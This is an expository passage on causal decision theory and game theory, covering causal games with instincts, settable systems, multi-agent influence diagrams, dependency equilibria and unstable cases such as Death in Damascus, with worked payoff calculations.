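A prisoner can follow instinct, override it with a fixed act, or notice it and choose an act that depends on it. Maiti and colleagues match these to observation, intervention and counterfactuals, the three levels of causal reasoning. A counterfactual strategy is a function from instincts to acts. With two acts there are four such functions: follow the instinct, always cooperate, always defect, or oppose the instinct. The first three are already available by following or overriding the instinct, so only opposing it is new.

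The next table, calculated from the table of circumstances, gives the first prisoner's payoffs when both prisoners misread their situations. The game is symmetric, so swapping rows and columns gives the second prisoner's payoffs.

| First prisoner | Other follows instinct | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other opposes instinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instinct | −2.46 | −1.26 | −8.88 | −7.68 |
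| Cooperates | −2.70 | −1.02 | −6.96 | −5.28 |
| Defects | 0 | −0.48 | −1.92 | −2.40 |
| Opposes instinct | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 |

Maiti and colleagues describe how two prisoners might move through this table. Both begin by following instinct and get −2.46. The first then reasons that defecting is better and gets 0, while the second falls to −8.88. The second defects too, and both get −1.92. Ordinary game-theoretic analysis ends here, because neither can gain by switching to another fixed act. But the second prisoner notices that its instincts are reliably wrong and acts against them, which raises its payoff to 0 and lowers the first prisoner's to −2.40. When the first does the same, both get 0 and neither can gain by changing strategy.

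The result doesn't depend on this story about the order of moves. Opposing instinct is better than following it or always cooperating, whatever the other prisoner does. Once both prisoners rule out those two strategies, opposing instinct is also better than always defecting, so the only equilibrium is for both to oppose instinct. When both prisoners read their situations correctly, the only equilibrium is for both to follow instinct, and they again get 0.

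### Generality and equilibrium

Maiti and colleagues present a theorem that causal games are strictly more general than ordinary ones. For any ordinary game, there are two causal games with the same interventional payoffs, one with a better outcome than the ordinary equilibrium and one with a worse outcome. "Better" here means at least one player gains and none loses.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose each player has an instinct set by a fair coin flip, and gains b if their act matches it or loses b if it doesn't. A fixed act matches the instinct half the time, so the average interventional payoffs don't change. If both players follow their instincts, they average 1.5 + b each, which is 2.5 when b = 1 and 0.5 when b = −1, compared with 1 for mutual defection.

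The proof in the 2025 paper has a gap. It draws the instinct from the equilibrium strategy, so the added term averages to zero only if that strategy gives every act the same probability. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium is to defect with certainty, the term would change the ordinary payoffs. The paper also states the theorem for equilibrium payoffs, but players who can override a harmful instinct would do so. *Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) instead compares the ordinary equilibrium payoffs with the payoffs from following instinct, and its added term does average to zero.

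The 2025 paper also defines a causal Nash equilibrium. Each player first chooses which kinds of action to consider and then chooses a strategy of those kinds. The payoffs for the first choice are the equilibrium payoffs of the restricted game. Such an equilibrium always exists, because both stages are finite games and Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, possibly with randomised strategies. The paper also proves that if the first stage has an equilibrium without randomisation, no player gains by switching alone to different kinds of action. This follows almost directly from the definition.

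The first stage matters because having more options can hurt a player. If the other player's strategy is fixed, an extra option never lowers a player's best payoff, but the other player may respond to it. In one of Maiti and colleagues' examples, a player who can't oppose instinct overrides it, the other player follows instinct, and both get 0. If the first player can oppose instinct, doing so is better whatever the other does. The other player then stops following instinct, and both get −1. The first player would like to give up the option, for instance by refusing to notice its instinct. Giving it up helps only if the other player knows about it, and Maiti and colleagues assume that both players do.

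### Is this an ordinary game with more strategies?

The table with four strategies for each prisoner is an ordinary game, and its equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Maiti and colleagues accept that a causal game can be written out in this way but argue that the causal model is still needed to work out the payoffs for following or opposing an instinct, and to say how a player would carry out these strategies. They add that their equilibrium concept depends on the different kinds of action, and that a player who can't see the other's instincts needs the model to learn the payoffs.

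These are good reasons to use a causal model to build the table. They also show that other formalisms, such as multi-agent influence diagrams, lack a rule for what a player does by default. But they don't show that the prisoners need a new theory of rational choice. In a later paper, *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim say that each stage of their repeated games reduces to a Bayesian game. This is a standard kind of game in which each player has private information, called a type, and chooses an act for each type. Here the type is the player's instinct.

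CDT can handle this game if the modeller treats the instinct as an observation. Suppose both prisoners misread their situations and the second acts against instinct. If the first feels like cooperating, its circumstances are adverse, so cooperating is worth 0.6 × (−14) + 0.4 × (−1) = −8.8 and defecting is worth 0. If it feels like defecting, its circumstances are favourable, so cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 0.6 × (−8) + 0.4 × (−3) = −6. CDT recommends acting against the instinct in both cases. It recommends always defecting only if the modeller leaves the instinct out of the model.

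The experiments in *Learning in Causal Markov Games* also fit this reading. In one, simulated agents try to reach moving targets while gusts of wind black out their sensors. During a blackout, some agents receive an "intuition", the best move towards the target computed from the true positions. They score about 8 points better on average than agents without it (−24.0 against −31.9). This is evidence that the extra information is valuable, but the experiment doesn't test whether agents with the same information do better by reasoning counterfactually.

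### What the agent has to notice

To use an instinct, an agent must notice it before acting. This is difficult if the agent changes its mind several times while deliberating. Maiti and colleagues count only the final intention, just before the agent carries it out, as the instinct. To learn how instincts relate to payoffs, they use a procedure called counterfactual randomisation, in which they interrupt the agent at that moment, record what it was about to do, and have it perform a randomly chosen act instead. In a simulation with 100,000 rounds, a player who saw its own instincts but never the other player's learned the payoffs in the table to within about 0.05.

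The definition raises Pearl's problem again. Suppose a prisoner decides to oppose its instinct. An observer who interrupted it just before it acted would record the act opposite to its instinct as its intention. Maiti and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could go on reconsidering forever. To avoid this, a modeller could separate the instinct from the decision about what to do with it, as the variable I does for Joe.

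The instinct must also keep indicating the same thing once the agent starts using it. A prisoner who learns that its instincts are usually wrong might begin to have better ones, just as a student who believes the study may no longer resemble the students in it. If its instincts became accurate and it kept acting against them, it would get −7.68 against a prisoner whose acts still suited the circumstances. We can't rule this out from the payoff table, which is calculated on the assumption that the rule for producing instincts stays the same.

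### Why the prisoners do better

The prisoners' circumstances and instincts are independent. In equilibrium, each cooperates with probability 0.4 whatever the other does, so neither prisoner's act is evidence about the other's. The improvement from −1.92 to 0 therefore doesn't come from correlation between their reasoning. In the worked Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, EDT recommended cooperating because a common cause linked the two acts.

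The prisoners do better because each one's act suits its own circumstances, not because they cooperate often. Both cooperate in only 16% of cases, and both defect in 36%. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma only on average, not in any row of the table of circumstances. If both prisoners are in adverse circumstances, for example, mutual defection is better for both than mutual cooperation. The result therefore gives no reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the payoffs are known and don't depend on hidden circumstances.

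Maiti and colleagues also describe a version in which instinct carries no such information. Each prisoner has a 0.9 chance of feeling like cooperating, and the payoffs are the averages from the bottom row. If both follow instinct, they get about −1.5 each, which is better than mutual defection. But either prisoner could raise their own payoff to about −0.6 by always defecting, so following instinct is not an equilibrium.

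Thumm (2025), in *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, tests games in which one player moves first and the other sees the move. Letting players use their instincts never improved on the ordinary equilibrium in 100 test runs, half on randomly generated games and half on games designed to favour instinct. Thumm argues that the second player responds only to the act it sees, however the first player chose it, and concludes that no equilibrium based on best responses can benefit from instinct.

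This conclusion is too broad. Suppose the prisoners who misread their situations move in turn. If the first opposes its instinct, its act reveals its circumstances. The second prisoner's best response is still to oppose its own instinct, so both get 0. With fixed acts, both would defect and get −1.92. Thumm's argument assumes that a good instinct picks the same act as deliberation would, so the instinct adds nothing to deliberation. His results probably apply to games where instincts carry no information about hidden payoffs.

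## Two choosers in one model

In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, CDT's recommendation depends on p, the probability that the opponent cooperates. But the opponent is choosing too, and needs to know how likely the agent is to cooperate. A causal model with one chooser treats the opponent as part of the environment, so the modeller has to supply p.

The obvious way to add the second chooser is to give each act an equation that depends on the other:

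A := the best reply to O

O := the best reply to A

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to either act, so the equations have one solution. In the Stag Hunt they have two, both stag and both hare. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The equations for this game have no solution, because whatever the players show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side. The graph for these equations also contains a loop between A and O, which the definition of a causal graph rules out. The loop would be wrong about the story too, since neither prisoner's act influences the other's.

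Games with several solutions also come up in applied work. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, model deterrence as a game of Chicken. A defender threatens to retaliate and either means it or is bluffing, while an adversary decides whether to attack. If the threat is real and the adversary attacks, each side loses 1,000. If neither side randomises, the game has two stable outcomes: a real threat with no attack, and a bluff with an attack. Under the paper's payoffs, the defender should mean the threat only if the probability of an attack is below 1 in 1,000, but the payoffs do not determine whether it is.

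### Settable systems

The economists White and Chalak (2009) suggest in *Settable Systems* that this kind of problem may be one reason Pearl's causal models have had less influence in economics than elsewhere. Pearl's definition requires the equations to have exactly one solution for each setting of the background factors. Without a unique solution, the model has no function giving the value one variable would take if another changed. A version by Joseph Halpern drops the requirement and therefore lacks this function.

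White and Chalak's first example has only one optimiser. A program predicts Y from X with the formula α + βX and looks for the α and β that make the average squared error smallest. Suppose that it holds one weight fixed and optimises the other. The best values are

α := mean of Y − β × mean of X

β := (mean of XY − α × mean of X) / mean of X²

If X varies, these equations have one solution. But if X is always 1 and Y averages 5, both reduce to α + β = 5, which has infinitely many solutions. Pearl's definition then excludes the system, although the program's behaviour is easy to work out. If someone fixes β at 2, for example, the program sets α to 3.

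A settable system gives each variable two roles. Its setting is a value that other variables respond to, and its response is the value that optimisation produces. The first equation then relates the response of α to a setting of β, and makes sense even if the pair of equations has no unique solution. The modeller also divides the variables into blocks and specifies how each block responds to given settings of the others. The program chooses α and β jointly if they are in one block, but if they are in separate blocks, each responds to any setting of the other.

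In a game, each player's act can have its own block. A stag hunter's response is stag if the other hunter's setting is stag, and hare if it is hare. These are causal claims about what a hunter would do, and they hold whether the game has one equilibrium, several or none. In an equilibrium, every setting equals the corresponding response. If there are several equilibria, the modeller still has to specify how the players arrive at one of them.

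### Causal games

Koller and Milch took a different approach with multi-agent influence diagrams, which have three kinds of node. Chance nodes have probabilities, as in an ordinary graph. Utility nodes hold each agent's payoffs. Decision nodes have no probabilities until an agent chooses a decision rule, which gives the probability of each act given each possible observation. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent sees that variable before acting. An agent's policy is the set of rules for all its decision nodes.

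Once every agent has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary probabilistic graph. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal game as a diagram of this kind whose arrows are causal whatever policies the agents choose. The truncated factorisation then works for any set of policies.

As a causal game, the Prisoner's Dilemma is

A → U ← O

A → V ← O

where V is the opponent's utility. The single-agent model left V out, but a causal game needs it, because the opponent chooses O to make V as large as possible.

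The model no longer includes the common cause T, because an arrow from T to A would mean that the agent sees T, and the players in the worked example don't. A policy fully determines the probabilities of an act, so no unseen factor can also influence the act. The players' acts are therefore independent once their policies are fixed. A modeller who wants an unseen temperament to influence the players' acts has to draw those acts as chance nodes, which don't represent choices.

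Neither prisoner observes anything before acting, so each policy is a single number. Let x be the probability that the agent cooperates and y the probability that the opponent does. The agent's expected utility is

2xy + 3(1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 + 2y − x

and the opponent's is 1 + 2x − y. A policy is a best response if no other policy does better against the other players' policies, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies that are all best responses to each other. Here the best response is x = 0 for every y, and y = 0 for every x. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each. The modeller no longer has to supply p, because solving the game gives p = 0.

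In the Stag Hunt, the agent's expected utility is 2 + x(3y − 2). The threshold for hunting stag is again 2/3, and when y is exactly 2/3, every x is equally good. So there are three equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 2/3. The agent's expected utilities in these are 3, 2 and 2, respectively.

Hammond and colleagues answer a question about a causal game with a set of answers, one for each equilibrium. The probability that the other hunter goes after a stag is 0, 2/3 or 1. We can then ask what holds in every equilibrium, for example that each hunter's expected payoff is at least 2. Giving the whole set is more accurate than picking one value arbitrarily, but a CDT agent still needs a single p, or at least a probability for each equilibrium.

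### Mechanism variables

The arrows of a causal game show how acts affect payoffs, but not how payoffs affect which policies the agents choose. Hammond and colleagues therefore give every node an extra parent, called a mechanism variable, which fixes how the node responds to its other parents. For a decision node, the mechanism variable is the agent's decision rule. For any other node, it is the table of probabilities or payoffs. MacDermott and colleagues also use mechanism variables to compare decision theories.

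In the Prisoner's Dilemma, write Π(A) and Π(O) for the players' decision rules and Θ(U) and Θ(V) for their payoff tables. The new part of the graph is

Θ(U) → Π(A) ⇄ Π(O) ← Θ(V)

with an arrow from each mechanism variable to its own node. The arrows into Π(A) show what the agent may need to take into account when choosing a policy: its own payoffs and the opponent's policy.

The loop in this graph is between the two players' policies, and the graph of acts and payoffs still has none. The loop exists because the same diagram covers every two-player game of this shape. Each player's best policy depends on the other's in the Stag Hunt, but not with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

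The rule that produces Π(A) can select more than one policy. If the rule is to play a best response, and each player has one decision, the solutions are the Nash equilibria. A modeller can substitute another rule, such as accepting any policy within a small margin of the best.

### Interventions before and after the policies

In a game, the effect of an intervention depends on whether the players learn of it in time to change their policies. Suppose someone imposes a fine of 2 for defecting. The payoffs become

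| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| First player defects | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

If the players know about the fine before they choose their policies, cooperating is better by 1 whatever the other does. Both cooperate, each gets 2, and nobody pays the fine. If the fine comes as a surprise afterwards, both have already defected, and each gets 1 − 2 = −1. The two interventions produce the same payoff table, but each player ends up with 3 less when the fine comes afterwards.

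The announced fine is an intervention on Θ(U) and Θ(V), and it affects the players' policies through the arrows into Π(A) and Π(O). The surprise fine is an intervention on U and V themselves, which have no arrows leading to a policy. Subtracting the fine from the payoffs in old records gives an estimated effect of −1, which is correct only if nobody expected the fine.

Hammond and colleagues use a game in which workers may go to university to impress a firm. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and the firm sees only whether they went. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. If someone forces every worker to go without the firm knowing, the average payoff for workers can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. It is −1.5 if the game was in an equilibrium where nobody went to university and the firm had decided to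 reject anyone who did. If the firm knows about the compulsion, it learns nothing from a degree and hires everyone, because hiring at random is better for it than hiring nobody. The average payoff for workers is then exactly 3.5.

CDT's do(A = a) intervenes after the policies are chosen, since it changes the agent's act but not the opponent's policy. Committing openly to a policy intervenes on Π(A), and the opponent can respond to that. In Chicken, suppose the equilibrium is for the agent to swerve and the other driver to go straight. If the agent goes straight without warning, they crash and the agent gets 0. If the agent first visibly commits to going straight, the other driver's best response is to swerve, and the agent gets 3. Commitment doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best response to a player committed to cooperating is still to defect.

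### Partly visible interventions and strategies over time

An intervention may also be visible to only some players. If only the first prisoner hears about the fine, the first cooperates and gets 0, while the second defects and gets 3 − 2 = 1. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to such cases. They prove that every intervention in a causal game is a combination of four kinds: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding an ordinary variable and removing one. They also show how to order any set of interventions so that each player chooses a policy when exactly the interventions visible to that player have been made.

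Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each prisoner serves two years if both defect and one year if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, the cooperator serves five years and the defector goes free. A designer offers to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but tells only one of them, Alice. Alice now sees two equilibria and picks one at random, while Bob still defects. The reward therefore raises the expected total sentence from 4 years to 4.5.

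The result requires Alice to give no weight to the chance that Bob defects, and then to toss a coin between two equally good options. This is a generous assumption, because even with the reward, cooperating is only as good for her as defecting if Bob cooperates, and three years worse if he defects. The example is therefore better evidence that hidden interventions can backfire than that this one would backfire.

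Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, add time to a structural causal model by turning it into a map of states in which agents earlier in the causal graph move first. In one example, a car has a distracted driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The driver and the detector act first and the assistant second, which gives 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 states. If there is an obstacle, the detector signals, the assistant brakes and the car doesn't crash. Without the signal, the assistant would have driven on, so the signal is a cause of the safe outcome.

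Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's acts caused an outcome, in Halpern and Pearl's sense, if and only if the group had a strategy that would have prevented it while everyone else acted as the model prescribes. So when two prisoners both defect, the opponent's defection caused the agent to get less than 2, and the agent's own defection did not. Their model has no utilities, so it can show what a player could have prevented but not what the player should choose.

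### Nash, correlated and dependency equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium the players' acts are independent. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, allows them to depend on a shared signal. A device draws a pair of acts from a known probability distribution and shows each player only their own act. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying when the other obeys.

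This can help in Chicken. Suppose a traffic light signals one driver to swerve and the other to go straight, and each driver is equally likely to get either signal. If the other driver obeys, a driver told to swerve gets 1 by obeying and 0 by going straight, and a driver told to go straight gets 3 by obeying and 2 by swerving. So both obey, and each gets 2 on average. If they instead randomised independently, each would get 1.5 on average in equilibrium.

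A signal can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player told to cooperate gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever signal the other player receives, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. The same reasoning applies to a player who knows T.

Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, changes what each player compares. Take any joint distribution P over the players' acts. It is a dependency equilibrium if, for every act a that the agent performs with positive probability and every alternative a′,

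Σ P(o | a) × U(a, o) ≥ Σ P(o | a′) × U(a′, o)

and the same holds for the opponent. Each player maximises conditional expected utility, as in EDT, and both use the same distribution.

The worked example from earlier is not a dependency equilibrium. Its players cooperate half the time, although the EDT value is 1.64 for cooperating and 1.36 for defecting, so they should never defect. If both acts have positive probability, they must have equal values. With these payoffs, that requires P(O = C | A = C) to exceed P(O = C | A = D) by exactly 1/2. Spohn finds a family of distributions that meet this condition for both players, one for each probability x of cooperating:

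| x | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the opponent cooperates | Both defect | Value to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In general, the opponent cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if the agent cooperates and x/2 if the agent defects, and either act is worth 1 + x. At x = 0.5 the players make the same choice in 75% of games, the threshold at which EDT was indifferent. A second family favours one player over the other, with payoffs ranging from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2.

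### Why mutual cooperation qualifies

If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the agent defects is undefined. Spohn therefore lets a distribution qualify if it is the limit of a sequence of distributions that each give every pair of acts a positive probability, and if the inequality holds in the limit.

For mutual cooperation, let both players defect with probability ε, let each defect alone with probability ε², and let both cooperate the rest of the time. Then

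P(O = C | A = D) = ε² / (ε + ε²) = ε / (1 + ε)

which approaches 0 as ε shrinks, while P(O = C | A = C) approaches 1. At ε = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 2.00 and defecting about 1.02. In the limit the values are 2 and 1, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. More generally, Spohn argues that any pair of acts at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends this result to games in which players have private information.

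Whether mutual cooperation passes the test depends on the sequence chosen. Suppose each player instead defects by mistake with probability ε, independently of the other. Then P(O = C | A = D) is 1 − ε, defecting has an expected payoff of almost 3, and mutual cooperation fails. Spohn's definition requires only that one suitable sequence exist. Satisfying it therefore shows that a player could consistently believe that if they defect, the other player will too, but gives no reason to believe it.

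Matching Pennies shows how permissive this is. In one dependency equilibrium the coins always match, so the same player always wins. The loser gains nothing by switching sides, because under the shared distribution the winner's coin will match whichever side the loser shows.

Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria: Boundary Cases and Their Real Algebraic Geometry*, loosen the definition further by letting the sequences contain numbers that are not probabilities. This makes the outcome in which only one prisoner cooperates a dependency equilibrium. Spohn's definition excludes it because the lone cooperator gets the worst payoff in the game and would do better by defecting, whatever the opponent did.

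Games usually have many more dependency equilibria than Nash equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) points out that the Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points. The equations for dependency equilibria, however, have a curve or higher-dimensional surface of solutions. The paper studies an intermediate concept in which a graph specifies which players' acts may depend on each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is at least as good for both players as any other dependency equilibrium, so it is a natural choice. Spohn has no general rule for choosing between equilibria when several are unbeaten.

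### Spohn's reflexive justification

Spohn was motivated by the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times. Both players will defect in the last round, so cooperating in the round before can't earn a reward. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both players defect from the start. Spohn found this conclusion appalling and decided that the theory of the single game had to change.

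Spohn had long held that an act has no causes within the agent's own model, and so favoured two-boxing and defecting. But people explain and predict each other's choices, and he sees no reason they can't do the same with their own. He therefore adds a decision node, Δ, which represents the beliefs and desires on which the agent bases the decision, and draws an arrow from it to the act.

This alone doesn't change the recommendation, because agents know their own decision situation and learn nothing more about the act's causes from the act itself. Spohn would still smoke in the lesion case. The recommendation can change only if Δ has effects that don't pass through the act.

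His clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $1,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you firmly intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you sick for three hours, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. The graph is

money ← scan ← Δ → drinking → sickness

Suppose avoiding the sickness is worth $300 to you. Intervening on drinking then loses you $300, so at noon you have no reason to drink. Intervening on Δ gains you $700, because deciding to drink causes both the payment and the sickness. Spohn evaluates the decision. He thinks you can decide beforehand and later simply carry out the decision, and that if you plan to reconsider at noon, you never had the intention to drink.

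Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the agent decided before the prediction and the predictor detected the decision, an arrow runs from Δ to the prediction, and deciding to take one box causes the million to be there. If some earlier factor caused both the decision and the prediction, the agent should take both boxes. He thinks an agent who trusts the predictor enough may adopt the first causal model.

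For the Prisoner's Dilemma he draws

A ← Δ(A) ⇄ Δ(O) → O

and denies that the double arrow is an impossible causal loop. Deciding takes time, he says, so influence can pass back and forth between the two decisions, although neither act influences the other. He holds that rational players should see their decisions as entangled in this way even if they can't communicate, and that the entanglement must take the form of the best dependency equilibrium, which is mutual cooperation.

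### Correlation or influence

If the double arrow is right, CDT can recommend deciding to cooperate, for the same reason it recommends cooperating when the opponent sees the first move. The objection is that nothing in the story supports the arrow. The toxin puzzle has a brain scanner, and Newcomb's predictor may have observed the agent, but the prisoners are in separate cells. Drawing the arrow because their decisions are correlated repeats the modelling error described earlier, this time with decisions instead of acts.

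Spohn concedes that one may leave the arrow out, and that mutual defection then follows. He includes it because the players achieve a higher conditional expected utility if they see their situation that way. This may be a reason to want the influence to exist, but it is not evidence that the influence exists.

A common cause would explain the correlation without any influence between the cells. In the worked example, T would then influence both decisions:

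Δ(A) ← T → Δ(O)

An intervention on Δ(A) cuts the arrow from T, just as an intervention on A did, so deciding to defect is better by 1. Spohn's own treatment of Newcomb's problem implies the same, since he recommends two-boxing when a common cause explains the prediction.

The double arrow resembles the loop between Π(A) and Π(O) in a causal game, but that loop leads to defection, because the opponent's best response to an agent who commits to cooperating is to defect. For Spohn's argument to work, the opponent's decision has to follow the agent's instead. Each player may cooperate because they expect that deciding to defect would lead the other to defect, and if both expect this, the expectation is never tested. But two players who expect no such influence will both defect, and their experience won't contradict them either.

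Spohn regards his account of the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem as straightforward, but admits that the interdependence of the prisoners' decisions is less clear. His later work with Radzvilas and Rothfus places more weight on how the players affected each other before the game. This earlier influence is more plausible, but once it is over it acts as a common cause. It can support cooperation under CDT only if the agent's decision, and not just its background, also affected the opponent.

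## When the best act changes as the agent deliberates

In Chicken, an agent that is about to go straight may realise that the other driver is probably reasoning the same way, and then swerving becomes better. The best act can also change when only one agent is choosing, if someone has already acted on a prediction of what that agent will do. The agent's expectations about its own act are then evidence about the prediction, so CDT's recommendation can change as those expectations change.

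The best act can change as the agent deliberates because P(Y | do(X)) depends on the agent's probabilities at the time of the calculation. Intervening on the act doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the act's causes, including those it has inferred from what it expects to do. In Newcomb's problem, these inferences don't affect CDT's recommendation, because two-boxing is better whatever the agent believes about the box. In Death in Damascus, they make one act look better and the other look worse.

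### Death in Damascus

*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes the old story from which Gibbard and Harper took the problem. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death works from a book that lists a city for each person, based on a reliable prediction made weeks in advance. The man dies only if he is in the city listed for him.

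The graph is the same as in Newcomb's problem:

A ← T → D

A → U ← D

Here A is the city the agent chooses, D is the city where Death waits, and T is the disposition that the predictor studied. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time about each choice, and that survival is worth 1 and death 0. Let r be the agent's credence that it will go to Aleppo. Then

P(D = Aleppo) = 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r) = 0.01 + 0.98r

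An intervention on A does not change this probability. The agent survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, and the other way round, so the CDT values are

Aleppo: 0.99 − 0.98r

Damascus: 0.01 + 0.98r

An agent that expects to stay, with r = 0.1, values Aleppo at 0.892 and Damascus at 0.108, so CDT recommends fleeing to Aleppo. But if the agent then becomes confident that it will flee, raising r to 0.9, the values swap and CDT recommends staying. CDT values the acts equally only at r = 0.5, where each seems to offer an even chance of survival. EDT is indifferent because the chance of survival given either choice is 0.01.

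Now suppose that travelling to Aleppo costs 0.1. The acts balance when

0.99 − 0.98r − 0.1 = 0.01 + 0.98r

which gives r = 0.88/1.96, or about 0.45. Death must now seem a little more likely to be in Damascus, or the journey would not be worth its cost. Each act has a CDT value of 0.45 at this point. Under EDT, staying is worth 0.01 and fleeing −0.09, so the agent should stay.

### The Psychopath Button

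The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2007 that unstable cases are counterexamples to CDT. In his Psychopath Button case, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like that result but doesn't want to die, and thinks that anyone who would press the button is probably a psychopath.

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, supplies numbers. Pressing is worth 10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −100 if it is, while not pressing is worth 0. The agent gives itself a 0.01 chance of being a psychopath. That chance is 0.9 given that it presses and 0 given that it doesn't. The CDT value of pressing is therefore

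0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9

so CDT recommends pressing. Once the agent is sure that it will press, however, the value becomes

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89

(Arntzenius prints −80, apparently by mistake.) Egan objects that it is irrational to choose an act that you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.

Refraining is unstable too. If q is the agent's credence that it will press, its credence that it is a psychopath is 0.9q, and pressing is worth 10 − 99q. An agent that is certain it will refrain has q = 0, so it is certain that it is not a psychopath and values pressing at 10. The two acts have equal expected value when q is 10/99, or about 0.10.

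Armendt replies that Egan misdescribes CDT by taking it to hold the agent's initial views fixed, when an agent should use its current views. CDT recommends pressing at first, then refraining once the agent expects to press. Each recommendation is correct given the agent's beliefs at the time. Armendt also thinks the intuition against pressing comes from deliberating for one step and then stopping, even though another step would favour pressing again.

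The intuition may also reflect the stakes, since pressing wrongly loses 100 and refraining wrongly forgoes only 10. Joyce has suggested that loss aversion is involved. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the case against CDT, because anyone unpersuaded by Newcomb's problem should be unpersuaded by them too. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also defends CDT by appealing to what its supporters already accept about Newcomb's problem.

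### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Skyrms modelled how an agent might deliberate in such cases. The agent calculates the value of each act and becomes somewhat more confident that it will choose the acts that look better than what it currently expects to get. It then updates its other beliefs and calculates again. It reaches a deliberational equilibrium when the calculation gives it no reason to change its credences.

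For example, suppose an agent in the version of Death in Damascus without a travel cost starts with credence r = 0.1. In each round, it adds to r a quarter of the amount by which Aleppo's value exceeds Damascus's. Then r rises to about 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45, and approaches 0.5. If the agent adds three quarters of the difference instead, r overshoots, going to about 0.69, 0.41 and 0.54, but still settles at 0.5. An agent that becomes certain of whichever act looks better never settles, because r keeps switching between 0 and 1.

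Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent has to reach equilibrium before acting. Arntzenius thinks a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision, and so must always be in equilibrium. Joyce argues that an agent must use all freely available relevant information. Each round of deliberation provides some, so the agent should continue until there is no more. Skyrms does not require the agent to reach equilibrium, and Armendt agrees, because deliberation takes time and may not be worth continuing. On this view, an agent that has to stop early should do whatever looks best when it stops.

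At the equilibrium, the acts still in contention have equal value, so the equilibrium doesn't select one. Joyce permits the agent to pick any of them. Armendt notes that an agent who can see where its deliberation is heading can save time and just pick. Arntzenius says a decision consists in having the right credences about one's acts, so his theory doesn't evaluate the acts themselves. He admits this is "odd, to say the least". Schwarz says that in the Psychopath Button, CDT leaves the agent undecided and unsure whether it is a psychopath. But an agent that stays undecided until the chance to press the button has passed has in effect refrained from pressing it.

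The agent also leaves the equilibrium when it picks an act. If it picks Aleppo, it then expects to find Death there and wishes it had picked Damascus. Joyce and Armendt accept this regret as unavoidable, since the agent would regret either choice.

The equilibrium values can also be far from the results an observer would expect. Suppose 990 agents face the Psychopath Button and 10/99 of them press it. If 90% of those who press are psychopaths, then 90 of the 100 who press die. The average payoff across all 990 agents is about −9, although each agent valued both acts at 0 just before choosing. In Death in Damascus, an agent at equilibrium expects an even chance of survival in each city, but only 1% of such agents survive.

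### Paying for a pointless journey

Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that these values show a mistake in CDT that more deliberation can't correct. In their version, Death predicts perfectly, the agent values its life at $1,000 and the journey costs $1, so the equilibrium credence in fleeing is 0.4995. An agent that flees will certainly die and will also have wasted $1.

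Levinstein and Soares argue that CDT's dependency hypotheses leave out a way in which the world depends on the agent. To evaluate fleeing, a CDT agent that expects to stay imagines itself in Aleppo and Death in Damascus, a combination that a perfect predictor rules out. They would let the prediction vary with the output of the agent's decision procedure, as in functional decision theory. Then the agent dies in either city, and staying saves the dollar. EDT also recommends staying, but they reject EDT because it recommends giving in to blackmail in cases like Evidential Blackmail.

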